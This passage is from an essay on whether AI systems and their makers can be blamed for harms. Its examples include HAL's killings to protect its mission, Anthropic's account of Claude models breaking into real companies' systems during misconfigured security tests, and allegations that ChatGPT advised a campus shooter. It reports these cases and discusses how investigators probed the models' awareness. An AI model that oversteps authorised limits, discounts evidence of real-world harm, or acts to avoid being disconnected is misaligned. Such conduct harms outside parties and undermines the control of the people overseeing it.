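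This defence might cover the killing of Poole, who had talked about disconnecting HAL, but the three sleeping men threatened nobody. To defend those killings, Dennett had to suggest that HAL may have thought its disconnection would endanger the whole mission. He gave no verdict, and ended by asking what he would do himself if he valued such a mission above everything else. A jury would probably not accept this defence from a human officer who killed three sleeping colleagues to save a voyage of exploration. Valuing the mission that highly would explain the killings, but it seems more like a reason to blame the killer than an excuse.

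Dennett also held that someone who lets another person die out of fear for his own life is not a murderer. That would not apply to an AI model that cancelled the alert for the executive in the locked server room, even if it feared being replaced, because it would have stopped a rescue rather than failed to attempt one.

### What Anthropic meant by "reckless"

Clarke could tell readers what HAL was thinking, but investigators of real AI models have to infer what a model was thinking from evidence. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

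In July, Anthropic thought that the first three incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so there is little sign that any model set out to hurt outsiders.

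The three models Anthropic studied closely differed in what they seemed to know. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, partly because the fictional target had the same name. It was like a demolition worker who knocks down the wrong house, knowing the house is real and meaning to destroy it, but thinking he has permission. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

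An unnamed research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. That it stopped may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's live database. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. But when separate copies of the model were shown the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model was therefore able to notice where it was, which supports Anthropic's description of the model's assessment as "negligent".

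But there is also evidence that the model was aware of the risk. Anthropic paused copies of it at different points and asked whether their actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, the copies acknowledged in up to 88% of their answers that they might. By the time it published the software, they almost never did. A man who buys a very cheap bicycle may similarly talk himself out of an early suspicion that it was stolen. Anthropic did not find that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, including itself.

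In another experiment, Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the surroundings were real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic told the model outright that it was on the public internet, it dropped the original plan every time, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model mostly held back when told that the danger was certain, but not when told that it was probable. This is close to the legal distinction between recklessness and knowledge. A reckless driver may overtake on a blind bend but refuse to if he can see a car coming.

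Anthropic defines recklessness differently, as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. This describes how a model tends to behave, and would fit even a system that didn't know it was taking a risk. Anthropic could therefore call Mythos 5 reckless without implying that it deserves blame. Readers may still take the word as an accusation, because people readily judge a robot reckless if they think it knew of a risk.

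To find Mythos 5 guilty, we would also need to know that it can respond to moral reasons well enough to answer for its conduct. The evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems the exercise covered, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. A model that loses track of a limit so quickly is more dangerous, but it may also be less blameworthy, because it responds only weakly to the reasons for stopping.

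People contributed to the incidents too. The misconfiguration was in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and TechSpot quotes Anthropic as admitting a "failure of operational security". Anthropic also thinks it was wrong to leave some exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits out of Mythos 5's training. Its tests at the time had shown only a slight decline in behaviour, and employees found the resulting model easier to use. By that account, the company misjudged a risk rather than knowingly accepting a grave one.

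### If ChatGPT were a person

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner is awaiting trial for the shootings. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot gave Ikner significant advice, including about weapons and when the campus would be busiest. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". It explains that under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as responsible as the person who commits it.

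OpenAI denies responsibility. A spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

Uthmeier's comparison depends on which person we put in ChatGPT's place. A gun-shop assistant who guessed what a customer was planning and kept advising him might well be an accomplice. A librarian who answered the same questions without seeing where they led normally would not be, because an accomplice has to intend to help with the crime. We tend to imagine that a person reading the whole conversation would become suspicious. Whether ChatGPT recognised a planned attack is a separate factual question. Investigators could pause copies of the model at each stage of the conversation and ask them what the user seemed to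 be planning. Correct guesses would show only what the model could infer, not that it wanted to help him or could be held responsible for helping.

Uthmeier's office is investigating whether OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is criminally responsible. Newsday quotes Uthmeier as conceding that ChatGPT is not a person. His office has demanded the company's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others, along with lists of its managers and of employees who work on ChatGPT.

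Lawyers quoted in The Straits Times' *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* thought negligence or recklessness would be the most plausible charges. One of them, Matthew Tokson, said a clearer case would probably include internal documents in which the company recognised the risks but didn't take them seriously enough. Such documents would show what people at OpenAI knew, regardless of what the chatbot understood. Others reject holding the company responsible. In WLRN's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe*, the AI strategist Jill Schiefelbein compares OpenAI to a car manufacturer whose customer uses a car to commit manslaughter. The comparison is fair if ChatGPT merely supplied facts. But because a car does not advise its driver, the comparison is weaker if ChatGPT tailored its advice to an attack it had reason to suspect.

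In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law that would allow criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it would target companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. They could face fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of their business in Florida. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that nobody had yet drafted the bill, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove that anyone at the company was at least negligent. Legislators will not consider it before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session.

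The criminal investigation was still open in September, and Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. Florida is also suing OpenAI in a civil case and has asked for limits on the company's development work, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Survivors and victims' families have brought their own suits. In November, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers want the evidence from the state's investigation of ChatGPT, including anything that might help him. His trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027.

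### Whether anyone is left to blame

Prosecutors may find that nobody at a company had a guilty mind. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem the responsibility gap. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. The makers and users of a machine that learns often can do neither, but the machine can't fairly be blamed either.

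Sparrow thought that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon, and argued that the people who program and deploy it may not be to blame either. Suppose such a weapon massacres soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong targets. Sparrow also compared blaming them for the weapon's own choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent it into battle did not order the massacre and could not have predicted it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

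In 2016, John Danaher identified a further problem, the retribution gap. When someone dies, people want to punish a culprit, but if a robot caused the death, they may find no one who deserves it. Danaher worried that they would then turn on scapegoats or lose confidence in the legal system. People may strongly demand punishment even when a death was nobody's fault, so a retribution gap does not prove that a guilty person has escaped punishment.

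One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can be to blame for releasing something they cannot predict. If a man lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground, he cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which child it would bite. Likewise, the programmers' warning about wrong targets makes the officer who ignored it look more reckless. He would be guilty of taking that risk, but not of ordering a massacre. The families of the dead might then find his punishment too light, and this reply does not solve that part of Danaher's problem.

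The reply also depends on what people could foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that it is hard to call a user negligent if he had no reason to expect an AI agent's crime, though this will become easier as the dangers of agents become widely known. After the break-ins of 2026, for example, a company that ran similar tests without checking the internet connection would have much less excuse.

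Some lawyers would go further and treat foreseeable harm as intended. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds this reasoning in the European Union's AI Act and calls it circular, because it counts a developer as intending any foreseeable outcome. The reasoning also erases the difference between negligence and purpose. A carmaker can foresee that some of its customers will die in crashes, but it does not intend their deaths.

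California has removed one way of exploiting the gap. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so the law does not make a company liable for everything its robot does.

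That leaves cases in which everyone was careful and a robot still killed someone. If the robot cannot be morally responsible for its conduct, the death may be an accident, as when a well-maintained car skids on ice that nobody could have seen. The family can sometimes get compensation under product liability law without anyone being found at fault.

If the robot can answer for its conduct, it may be the only wrongdoer. *Robot Criminals* argues that a robot could be criminally liable if it can make moral decisions, act on its reasons for them and communicate those reasons. Convicting it would not absolve any manufacturer or owner who was also at fault. This would close the gap only for robots that have these abilities. Convicting a robot without them would give the family someone to condemn, but the conviction would be false and might distract prosecutors from a careless manufacturer.
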